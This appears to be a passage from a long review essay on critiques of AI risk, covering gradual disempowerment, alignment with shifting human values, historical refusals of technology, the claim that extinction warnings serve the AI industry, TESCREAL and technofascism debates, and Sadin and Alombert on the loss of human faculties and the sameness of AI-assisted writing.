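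Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract under which studios may use AI but can't credit it as an author or force writers to use it. They won because the studios still needed them. This suggests that workers had more control in 2023 than Heystee allows, and that they could lose it in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Human values as a moving target

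Engineers who align an AI system with human values need to know what those values are. Nolen Gertz, a reader of Ellul and a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, objected in Commonweal in 2023 that people's current values are the ones that led them to build AI. He thinks people who value efficiency above everything else should ask whether their values suit human beings before asking whether AI conforms to them.

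Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and they admit in a footnote that culture shapes those wants. This means a system can become more aligned because people have grown used to it. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients has an AI system tell them their diagnoses. At first 700 would rather hear bad news from a person, so the hospital satisfies 300. Ten years later, many patients have never known anything else, and only 100 still ask for a person. The hospital now satisfies 900, so by this definition its alignment has tripled, although it has changed nothing and nobody has set out to manipulate anyone.

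Alignment researchers have studied the deliberate version of this problem. Kasirzadeh lists manipulation among the social risks of AI, and others have worried about recommendation programs that make users' tastes more predictable. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI system should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. His proposal would help a patient who could recognise what she had lost, but a patient who has never heard a diagnosis from a person has little to compare the machine's with.

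Bostrom once suggested that philosophers might leave some of the eternal questions to more capable successors, such as a superintelligence, and concentrate on making sure that such successors would exist. Religion & Liberty's *Jacques Ellul and the Idols of Transhumanism* sees this as applying what Ellul called technique to philosophy, replacing wisdom with an efficient division of labour. Like Bostrom's hope that a mature civilisation could still choose to live simply, the plan assumes that people could judge the answer for themselves after years of relying on the machine.

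The objection is also a problem for Ellul's readers. Parents, priests and neighbours have always shaped what people want, sometimes for the better, as when most people came to regard slavery as a crime. Critics who call present values corrupt need a standard to judge them by. Gertz appeals to "our humanity" and Kingsnorth to Christianity, but many people would accept neither. Kulveit and colleagues reply in their footnote that even if every culture shapes its members' preferences, one can still compare how cultures affect people's welfare. That seems right, though people also disagree about welfare.

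The objection also does not make extinction less alarming, because people in almost every culture want to go on living. It matters instead for an AI system that keeps people alive and satisfied. When developers test alignment, they usually check whether a model's answers match people's current preferences, and seldom how ten years of using the model would change those preferences. Some of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose would partly fill this gap. They would track how many major business decisions AI systems make and how much of what people read and watch is made by other people, and these figures would not improve just because people forgot their earlier preferences.

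### Whether people can steer technology

The claim that people cannot direct technical development can be tested against history. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds a similar determinism in the work of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh. He complains that the feedback loops they describe only ever make matters worse, while the public watches and does nothing. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

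Two of Jedlička's examples are the Luddites and the Swing Riots, in which English farm labourers broke threshing machines from 1830 onwards. He concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, which understates what the Swing Riots achieved. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians he cites, found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and judged the labourers the most effective machine-breakers of the century. After the riots, the courts had nineteen people hanged and sent nearly 500 to Australia.

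Austria's experience bears on Heystee's example of nuclear energy. The country built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. In November 1978, when it was ready to start, 50.5 per cent of voters rejected it in a referendum, and it has never produced nuclear power. A defender of Ellul could point out that Austria stayed within the technical system, since it built a coal-fired plant nearby instead and has imported electricity from countries with nuclear power. But people who want to prevent superintelligence can stay within that system too, because they only need to refuse one technique, as Austria's voters did.

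Scientists have also restrained themselves. In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. Their colleagues largely complied. The next year a conference at Asilomar, in California, replaced the halt with safety rules that let the research continue. Governments relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience.

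Nobody in these cases expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage. Austria had other sources of electricity, farmers had cheap labour for threshing, and the biologists were few enough to know one another. But many governments and companies think the leader in AI will gain such an advantage. The precedents therefore show that people can sometimes refuse a technology, but they give only limited grounds for confidence that people can refuse AI.

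AI companies held some models back in 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its skill at hacking, but let selected organisations use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI examined the model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had lasted about two months, and Anthropic had added one technique to deal with a problem caused by another, as Ellul would have expected.

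By November, according to Axios, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. But a company can still use a model it doesn't sell to build the next one, and Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Companies have shown that they can control when a model comes out and who may use it, but not yet that they can choose not to build a powerful one.

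Whether anyone can stop companies from building such models also depends on why they build them. Heystee writes that Ellul would explain AI by technical needs, such as the need to process ever more data, rather than by curiosity or money. That is hard to believe of companies that borrow enormous sums in the hope of profit. If profit is the motive, governments can weaken it, for instance by making companies pay for the damage their systems do. But governments may struggle to do this because, as Gertz writes in Commonweal, politicians who don't understand a technology have to ask the people who make it how to regulate it.

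Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion, and that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down. His precedents also come from societies in which employers and rulers still needed people. Workers can't put pressure on a company by striking if it can run without them. If companies reach that point, resistance will work best before then. Jedlička gives some reason to think that it could come that early, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. He uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by the mere approach of superhuman AI.

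### What is left of the call to resist

Heystee ends by saying that people must urgently address the present loss of control, though telling people to resist technology seems pointless if nobody can steer it. In a footnote, Heystee relies on Ellul's own answer to the charge of determinism, which is that society could change direction if enough people opposed technique. Heystee also says that people's power to limit technical development will be marginal "so long as we live in a technological society". The claim that control is lost therefore holds only while people put efficiency first, and they could steer technology if they came to value something else more. Gertz defends Ellul in the same way, arguing that human decisions drive technical progress and that people could decide differently.

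This removes the contradiction, but it again makes Ellul impossible to refute, because any successful refusal would count as evidence that people's values had changed first. The Austrian referendum suggests that no deep change is necessary, since most of those who voted no presumably still wanted cheap electricity. Some feared an accident or worried about nuclear waste, and others wanted to embarrass the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost.

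In a 2023 essay, Kingsnorth recommended "technological ascesis", a form of self-denial modelled on Christian practice. He has no smartphone, turns off his computer at weekends and advises readers to decide in advance which devices they will refuse. People who live like this may preserve the experience of another way of doing things, which the hospital's patients had lost. Their restraint doesn't affect what a laboratory builds, and Kingsnorth doesn't expect politics to affect it either. He wrote that the moratorium requested in the open letter had not happened "and it never will".

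This prediction can help make itself true, as can the rival laboratories' forecasts about each other. If most people who fear superintelligence become convinced that no government will ever stop it, few of them will ask their government to try.

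## 2023 to 2026: the charge that warnings of extinction serve the industry

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it and continued to build more powerful systems. Many critics saw their warning as a sales pitch, much as Ganascia had when he wrote of arsonist firemen.

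Critics often combine several claims about why people warn of extinction. The French journalist Thibault Prévost thinks the warnings advertise the product. Cédric Mulet-Marquis, a physicist who teaches in a French secondary school, thinks they distract people from more ordinary harms. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the warnings to an ideology that justifies giving a few people enormous power. These claims can conflict, because an executive who sincerely expects AI to become godlike did not make up the prediction to impress investors.

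### Selling the end of the world

Prévost (2024), in *Les prophètes de l'IA*, describes start-ups that sell investors the imminent end of the world, caused by a machine so intelligent that it could save humanity or destroy it. The summary in Lux Éditeur's *Foreign Rights* catalogue adds that AI cannot really end the world but does threaten civil society and people's freedoms. It also claims that the people who developed the software called for a moratorium on research. But Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who head the leading companies, did not sign the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause. They signed the statement of May 2023, which proposed no particular measure. Musk signed the March letter in the same month that he registered his own AI company, xAI.

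*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways that talk of extinction can help a technology company. It makes the product sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff. It gives executives influence over frightened regulators who need advice. Those regulators may then write rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, or that apply only to future systems and don't address copyright or surveillance. Academics who give sincere warnings may help the companies without meaning to.

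The companies need investors. Gresea's *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle* (2026), an issue of a Belgian economics review, estimates that the American technology giants invested 400 to 500 billion dollars in AI in 2025. Companies that provide AI services earned between a tenth and a hundredth of that.

A warning can be true even if the industry profits from it, just as burglary figures can be accurate even though locksmiths benefit from them. Companies also rarely warn people about their own products. Mulet-Marquis himself recalls that cigarette makers hid the harm their products did. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the tobacco and energy industries, whose executives usually played risks down.

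One test of the executives' sincerity is how their companies responded when a legislature proposed binding rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risk that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans for these models and be able to shut them down.

| Company | Public position on extinction | Position on the California bill |
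|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the May 2023 statement | Opposed it |
| Google | Hassabis signed the May 2023 statement | Opposed it |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the May 2023 statement | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| xAI | Musk signed the letter asking for a pause | Musk supported it |
| Meta | Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, doubted speculative predictions | Opposed it |

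Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought it might burden the state's AI companies. OpenAI's record gives critics good reason to be suspicious. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models, which might have kept smaller rivals out. OpenAI then opposed the California bill, whose duties would have fallen mainly on the largest companies. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. But Meta, which had not warned of extinction, also opposed the bill, while Anthropic moved towards supporting it and Musk backed it. Whether a company had warned of extinction was therefore not a reliable way to predict how it would respond to a binding rule.

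Many of the people who warn of extinction have nothing to sell. Wiener and Good wrote about machines escaping control in the 1960s, decades before today's AI companies existed. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. OpenAI would also have had little reason to make its former staff keep quiet if fear were good advertising. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements kept employees from telling the authorities about safety risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that year, refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. The company later let him keep them.

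The philosopher Huw Price objects to judging warnings by their supposed motives. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replies to a 2023 Nature editorial that compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and said it benefited technology firms. He points out that Stuart Russell, a leading voice among those giving the warnings, is a professor at Berkeley. He also recalls the space shuttle Challenger. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

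Price concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. This is close to Jonas's rule and has the same weakness, which is that somebody still has to decide which warnings are credible. The comparison with Boisjoly is also less flattering to the heads of the AI companies than to Russell, because they warn of danger as Boisjoly did but continue developing the technology.

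In 2023 critics could reasonably suspect AI companies of exaggerating what their models would soon do. That suspicion is now largely out of date, since public models can complete tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The companies profit from sounding dangerous, and people should discount what executives say about the safety of their own products. But the premises of the existential risk argument don't depend on executives' claims.

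### Distraction from present harms

Mulet-Marquis makes the distraction charge in *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle*, which the Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre published in December 2025 with its own preface. He writes that some people scream about the Armageddon of a singularity so that everything else seems harmless or desirable by contrast, and he calls this an old technique of manipulation by fear. He also regards petitions for a moratorium as a diversion, because a delay of one, five or ten years would solve none of the problems AI creates.

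Mulet-Marquis expects people to give up their independence willingly, without any takeover by computers. Drivers already follow a satnav without looking for a route themselves, and he thinks people will soon consult AI about every small decision in the same way, and eventually won't understand why their independence was worth defending.

Yet he reasons about viruses in a way he condemns in others. He warns that one accident in a laboratory that makes viruses more contagious could cause a planetary disaster, and he wants to stop some research "at least for a time". He insists that he isn't inventing this to frighten people. Those who want to pause AI development could say the same, and he doesn't explain why a delay would be useful for virus research but pointless for AI.

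In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about extinction makes people care less about other harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

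As intended, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | First measurement | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (adjusted P below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
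| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It needs adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold of 0.05 three or four would pass by chance even if all were false. Only one of the six results clearly passes the threshold, and it shows more concern about immediate harms, contrary to the distraction charge. The fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact supports the charge, but it narrowly misses the threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

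The paper's title is therefore a little too firm. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more carefully, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments recorded opinions after participants had read a few headlines, so they could not show the effect of reading such headlines for years.

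They also could not show how institutions divide their time and money. A minister can be as worried about biased software as before and still spend the week's only free afternoon in a meeting about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues examine this version of the charge. According to the critics they discuss, talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to steer legislation the same way. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms.

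Risto Uuk and his co-authors find the charge largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Newsom, who vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, signed several on deepfakes and other current problems. Interest in AI ethics, as measured by internet searches, had grown or held steady. They concede that some distraction is possible, for instance if a company describes only imaginary future systems and plays down what its present ones do. Some safety measures also compete with one another, since removing offensive material from training data may reduce bias while doing nothing to prevent a takeover. Readers who judge arguments by motive would have to discount this one too, because Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter.

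Later events offer a rough test of their conclusion. Governments emphasised extinction at the first AI summit, in Britain in November 2023, and gave it much less attention at the Paris summit of February 2025. If discussion of extinction had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have gained attention in Paris. Instead, President Macron announced investments of 109 billion euros, and the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign even a general declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Governments seem to have given less attention to both kinds of concern because they were eager for investment.

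Fear of extinction also works poorly as a way to manipulate the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns based on it have not kept people mobilised. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives, a finding Anders would have recognised. They become more concerned when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. A company that wanted to keep the public quiet might therefore well talk about extinction, and campaigners who want to prevent extinction have good reason to mention present harms too.

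The charge that warnings of extinction distract from current problems can also serve the industry. Clegg was working for Meta, which opposed rules on the most powerful models, when he said that current problems deserved people's full attention. Marc Andreessen, who had invested a great deal of money in technology companies, wanted less regulation of AI. In 2023 he compared people who sincerely fear AI to the Baptists who campaigned for Prohibition, and the executives who support them to the bootleggers who profited from it.

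### TESCREAL and the quarrel over technofascism

In *The TESCREAL bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) coined an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism (an early, libertarian form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks forward to expansion into space), rationalism in Yudkowsky's sense, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to do the most good with the resources they have, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that its members pursue AGI as the way to a utopia for enhanced beings, and that people who fear AGI often share this hope with people who want to build it faster.

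In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, Torres recalls promoting longtermism for about a decade before deciding in 2019 that its wide acceptance could lead to catastrophe. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* discusses the journal issue in which the paper appeared, whose editors held that "shaping discourse about the AI industry is itself a form of power". Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether a label for such a loosely connected group of beliefs explains anything. The label does explain why Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a failure to reach technological maturity. It is less useful for predicting what someone will do about AI, because it covers both Kurzweil, who welcomes superintelligent AI, and Yudkowsky, who wants a treaty to prevent it.

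The thesis entered French-language debate through works such as *Apocalypse Nerds* (2025), by the journalists Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet. In *L'avenir du technofascisme*, an interview about the book, Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026) define technofascism as a combination of authoritarian libertarianism and a fascist way of exercising power. They see fascism as a process that can begin again in a new form. Their main examples are Andreessen, Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, a founder of the surveillance company Palantir. Tesquet says that when New York's police fell out with Palantir, they were free to cancel the contract, but the company would then withdraw its method of analysis and leave them with data they could no longer use.

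Hadjadji holds, on what she calls her more Marxist reading, that talk of the apocalypse hides the pursuit of contracts, land and energy, and that ideology does not drive these men. She is therefore only a partial ally of Gebru and Torres, who give the beliefs more weight as a cause. Thiel, one of the most powerful men in the industry, also fits the charge about warnings badly, because he regards the people who warn of extinction as enemies. In lectures on the Antichrist in 2025, he said that such a figure would now be a Luddite who wants to stop science, and he named Yudkowsky as an example.

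French-speaking critics disagree about the word "technofascism". Durand Folco (2026), in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, adopts it and says it caught on quickly after Silicon Valley's elites joined forces with Donald Trump's new administration. The Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre, in *Lettres simiesques*, calls technofascism real and well documented, and mocks left-wing academics for hunting an imaginary ecofascism instead. Éric Sadin rejects the word. He thinks it childish to point at the "big bad wolves" of technology, when companies and public institutions adopt AI to cut costs and billions of people use it because it makes life easier and more entertaining.

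According to Gresea, the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy uses "hyperagency" for the combination of technological strength, capital, political connections and ownership of vital infrastructure in the same hands. Musk and Thiel are hyperagents in this sense. In September 2022, for example, Musk refused to extend his company's satellite internet service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted it for an attack on Russian warships. Sadin is right that millions of willing users made such men powerful, but those users had no say when one businessman decided this military question. His decision would have mattered just as much if he had held different beliefs. Rouvroy's term seems the most useful of these descriptions because people can check who owns what without first agreeing on a definition of fascism.

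### Where the idea came from and who paid for it

Learning the thesis of instrumental convergence from a transhumanist doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, also developed the statistical method of regression. Hoes and Gilardi used regression to test the distraction charge, and nobody would reject their results because of Galton's views on human breeding. Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, such as the belief that AGI is humanity's destiny. They add that even critics of the TESCREAL movements admit they don't know how many AI developers hold these beliefs.

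The source of a claim matters more when other people have to take it on trust. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten is giving a personal judgement, so it is reasonable to ask who pays the researcher and whether anyone in the same circle would disagree.

The money came from a small group of donors. Thiel gave more than a million dollars to Yudkowsky's institute and was an early investor in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found research centres on existential risk and later led Anthropic's first large funding round. Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and became one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Politico reported in 2023 that it was also paying, through another organisation, for AI advisers in congressional offices. These donors thus had great influence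 over which dangers researchers studied, and some owned shares in the companies the research was about.

The warnings also helped to start the race to build AI. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that year. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and playing an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction has increased investment in AI, but this history suggests that it did early on, when a few donors and founders mattered most. Those donors and founders seem to have acted less to advertise than because they believed a dangerous machine was coming anyway and would be safer in their hands.

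People who draw up safeguards can repeat that mistake. If a government allowed only three trusted laboratories to build the most powerful systems, fewer people could make a fatal error, but the owners of those laboratories would gain the kind of power that Rouvroy describes. A plan to prevent extinction should explain who could take that power away.

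## 2025 to 2026: Sadin, Alombert and the loss of human faculties

Éric Sadin's books are about what people give up when they use AI willingly. He and Anne Alombert, who teaches philosophy at the University of Paris 8, both argue that people gradually lose the ability to write and decide for themselves when they let machines do both. Sadin thinks this loss is almost certain and permanent, while Alombert thinks it depends on how companies design and sell the machines.

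### A machine that states what is true

The title of Sadin's *L'intelligence artificielle ou L'enjeu du siècle* (2018) echoes Ellul's *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*, with AI in place of technique. Sadin argued that older programs stored and sorted information, whereas AI interprets a situation and states what is true about it. He called this aletheic power, after the Greek word for truth. In his view, such a system soon also tells people what to do, with varying force. A fitness app suggests a food supplement, a bank's program refuses a loan, and warehouse software dictates a worker's next movement. Sadin still held this view in November 2026, when Perfil's *Éric Sadin* (2026) quoted him as saying that the word of such a system acquires "the value of a truth that prescribes how to act".

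*L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, published by À contretemps, quotes a passage from the 2018 book in which Sadin says AI appeals to an old anxiety about how decisions will turn out, because it promises to remove both the doubt and the risk of being wrong. But citizens debate because they are in doubt, so he expected AI to end politics. D'Addario (2020) reports him saying that Francis Fukuyama was wrong to date the end of history to the triumph of liberalism after 1989, because the general use of AI is bringing it about now.

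There is good evidence that people defer to machines in this way. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right answer 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 per cent and 20 per cent.

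### The nightingales

*La Vie spectrale* (2023) is about generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, and about the metaverse, the virtual world where Meta expected people to work and meet. Few people used the metaverse, and Meta lost tens of billions of dollars on it. Generative AI spread much faster. In a talk in Buenos Aires in spring 2023, Sadin warned people against giving up control of their language (Página/12, 2023).

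He made this the centre of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025). The Spanish edition, *El desierto de nosotros mismos* (Sadin, 2026), begins with a fable about nightingales. Young birds learn to sing by listening to their elders, and in spring they compete. One morning a few of them announce the invention of automata that will compose songs on request. Almost all the others accept at once because the automata will free their time for other activities, though nobody ever learns what those activities are.

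The fable is about 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to À contretemps, Sadin had denied in 2018 that AI was a break in what it means to be human, but he now thinks the break has begun. Earlier machines took over heavy work and then routine mental tasks, but generative AI takes over speaking in one's own name and imagining things, which he considers the core of a person. L'échappée's announcement for *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025) lists three consequences: a standardised pseudo-language will become dominant, nobody will know where an image came from, and machines will do much of the work in services and culture.

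Sadin attributes people's enthusiasm to a two-century-old bargain. Factory workers gave up their skills because they had to earn a living. Later generations accepted similar losses in return for comfort, paid holidays and things to buy, and the smartphone extended the bargain to most of daily life. He adds that people lose for ever whatever they give up of themselves, except where a few determined individuals or groups hold on to it.

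The rule is too strong. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars in 2006 because satellites did it better, but resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy could attack the satellites. Sadin's history is also one-sided. Besonías (2026), in *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round*, objects that Sadin forgets that machines brought better medicine and food, and that without them he might be working twelve hours a day in a mine instead of writing philosophy. À contretemps admires the book but says he idealises the past. Schools before computers also taught obedience, and around 1900 some French teachers made their pupils do military drill, using rulers as rifles.

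### What Sadin says about superintelligence

Sadin says little about superintelligence and even less about extinction. In Verdú's interview *Eric Sadin* (2026), he dismissed the idea of a supreme intelligence like Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, as adolescent thinking. In Verdú's summary, people's own laziness is defeating them instead. The Skynet remark is an opinion about a film and doesn't address any of the five premises of the existential risk argument.

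Yet *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* describes AI as an omniscient force that will inspire people's acts, thoughts and relationships. Sadin calls this "total power". He told Libération (2025) that people were entering *anhumanité*, a time when they intervene less and less in the course of events. If permanent, that condition would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Sadin mocks one version of the argument, but his own view is close to another, gradual disempowerment, though he puts more of the blame on ordinary users.

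### Remedy and poison

Alombert's argument begins with Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*. The god Theuth offers writing to Thamus, the king of Egypt, as a remedy for bad memory. Thamus answers that people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memories and will repeat things they don't understand. Alombert finds three dangers in the dialogue: citizens forget, a culture that only recites stops developing, and the sophists, who sold persuasive speeches, gain power over people's minds. Plato calls writing a *pharmakon*, which means both remedy and poison.

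Jacques Derrida argued in 1968 that translators who choose one of the two meanings hide the point that writing helps memory and weakens it by the same means. Bernard Stiegler, who had studied with Derrida, applied the idea to every technology that records something, from the alphabet to social media. He also took from Marx the idea of proletarianisation, in which a worker's skill passes into a machine and the worker cannot get it back. In *Pharmacologie de l'« intelligence artificielle »*, Alombert (2025) extends this from manual skill to expression. Writing a letter takes imagination and memory, and each person's memories are different. Someone who leaves it to ChatGPT exercises neither faculty. She quotes Kant's complaint of 1784 about people who let a book think for them and a doctor choose their diet, and who need not think as long as they can pay. She adds that they can now pay for a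 ChatGPT subscription.

Alombert does not oppose machines in general. In Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine (2026), *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, a discussion with Henri Verdier, a former French ambassador for digital affairs, and the entrepreneur Philippe Lemoine, she says that intelligence has been artificial since people first shaped flints. She helped to develop a tool that turns the speech in online videos into text, so that a researcher can search for a word and go straight to the moment someone says it. A chatbot that answers without giving its sources does the researcher's work instead. Alombert insists that the difference is not only in how well people use a tool, because the two programs do different things and their makers built them for different reasons.

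A pharmakon can be anything from aspirin to heroin, so calling a technology one does not show how dangerous it is. Plato's own example, writing, turned out rather well. Few people can now recite an epic, but we know what Plato thought only because it was written down.

The three speakers hardly discuss extinction. Lemoine quotes a sentence from Alombert's book *De la bêtise artificielle* that puns on "singularity" to say that the real danger is the loss of singular ways of speaking. Verdier says that all talk of an AI starting a nuclear war arises because AI has no grasp of reality, since a model can answer a question about quantum mechanics but can't tell you where your keys are. Verdier misreads the argument, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about a system that understands its surroundings well enough to achieve its goals.

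### Whether models can only repeat the past

Sadin and Alombert trace part of the danger to the way language models work. Sadin told Libération that a model produces the word that has most often followed the one before, so its output tends to repeat what people have already said. He argued that human speakers connect ideas in their own ways and don't know what they will say next. He calls the models' output *thanatologos*, from the Greek words for death and speech. Alombert writes that models predict from averages of past data and so eliminate everything singular or new.

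A model uses the whole text so far to give every possible next word a probability. After "it's not the same", to adapt an example of Lemoine's, "thing" might get 90 per cent. The program then usually samples, meaning that it draws a word at random according to these probabilities. If the likeliest word has a 90 per cent chance at every step, the chance that a hundred-word answer contains only the likeliest words is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. The program therefore almost never produces the sequence that Sadin describes. This randomness does not amount to insight, since dice are unpredictable too.

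Reinforcement learning is a better answer to the claim. Engineers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust it to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. If one attempt in a thousand finds a proof, training can turn that rare attempt into the model's usual behaviour. The model's probable outputs then depend much more on what has worked than on what people have often written. The Go program AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that it estimated a human player would have chosen one time in ten thousand.

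The mathematical results of 2026 are even harder to reconcile with the claim. One of them concerns the 3SUM problem, which asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. With known methods, the work grew roughly with the square of the list's length, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could do substantially better. Many papers relied on that assumption, so a system that repeated the most common view in its data would have endorsed it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, with a proof that an internal Anthropic model produced and they simplified and strengthened. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992. The result is certainly new, though it has little practical use, since that change alone would save only about 1 per cent of the work for a list of a million numbers.

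Alombert could reply that the model recombined methods from existing papers, but mathematicians do that too. The claim that models can only repeat what is probable given past texts no longer holds, at least for tasks where a program or an expert can check the answer. Some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, can't be checked in the same way.

### Sameness in writing

Studies of AI-assisted writing support Alombert and Sadin much better. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. When writers could ask for up to five ideas, readers rated their stories about 8 per cent more novel than the unaided ones, and the least creative writers gained most. But the aided stories were more alike.

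At least some of this sameness comes from a standard method of alignment, the training on raters' preferences that Shakeri criticises, and not just from models averaging the past. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) compared essays that people wrote alone, with the language model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained on human ratings to make it more helpful. Only the essays written with InstructGPT were noticeably more alike than those written alone. Robert Kirk and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in models' own answers after training of this kind. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that even models from different companies give similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

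Another of Alombert's arguments doesn't depend on how models work internally. She tells Lemoine that software that predicts the end of a sentence also helps to write it, whereas a weather forecast does not produce the storm. Suppose 60 per cent of people end their emails with "best wishes". If a program suggests the phrase to everyone, and each year half of those who write something else adopt it, the share rises to 80 per cent, then 90, then 95. The prediction becomes more accurate because people have adapted to it. This is a small example of what Dupuy called a fixed point, a forecast that still holds after it is published.

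She also fears that companies will train later models on such text and make the problem worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in Nature in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rare cases first and eventually produce nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this collapse does not occur if developers keep the original human texts and add the generated ones to them.

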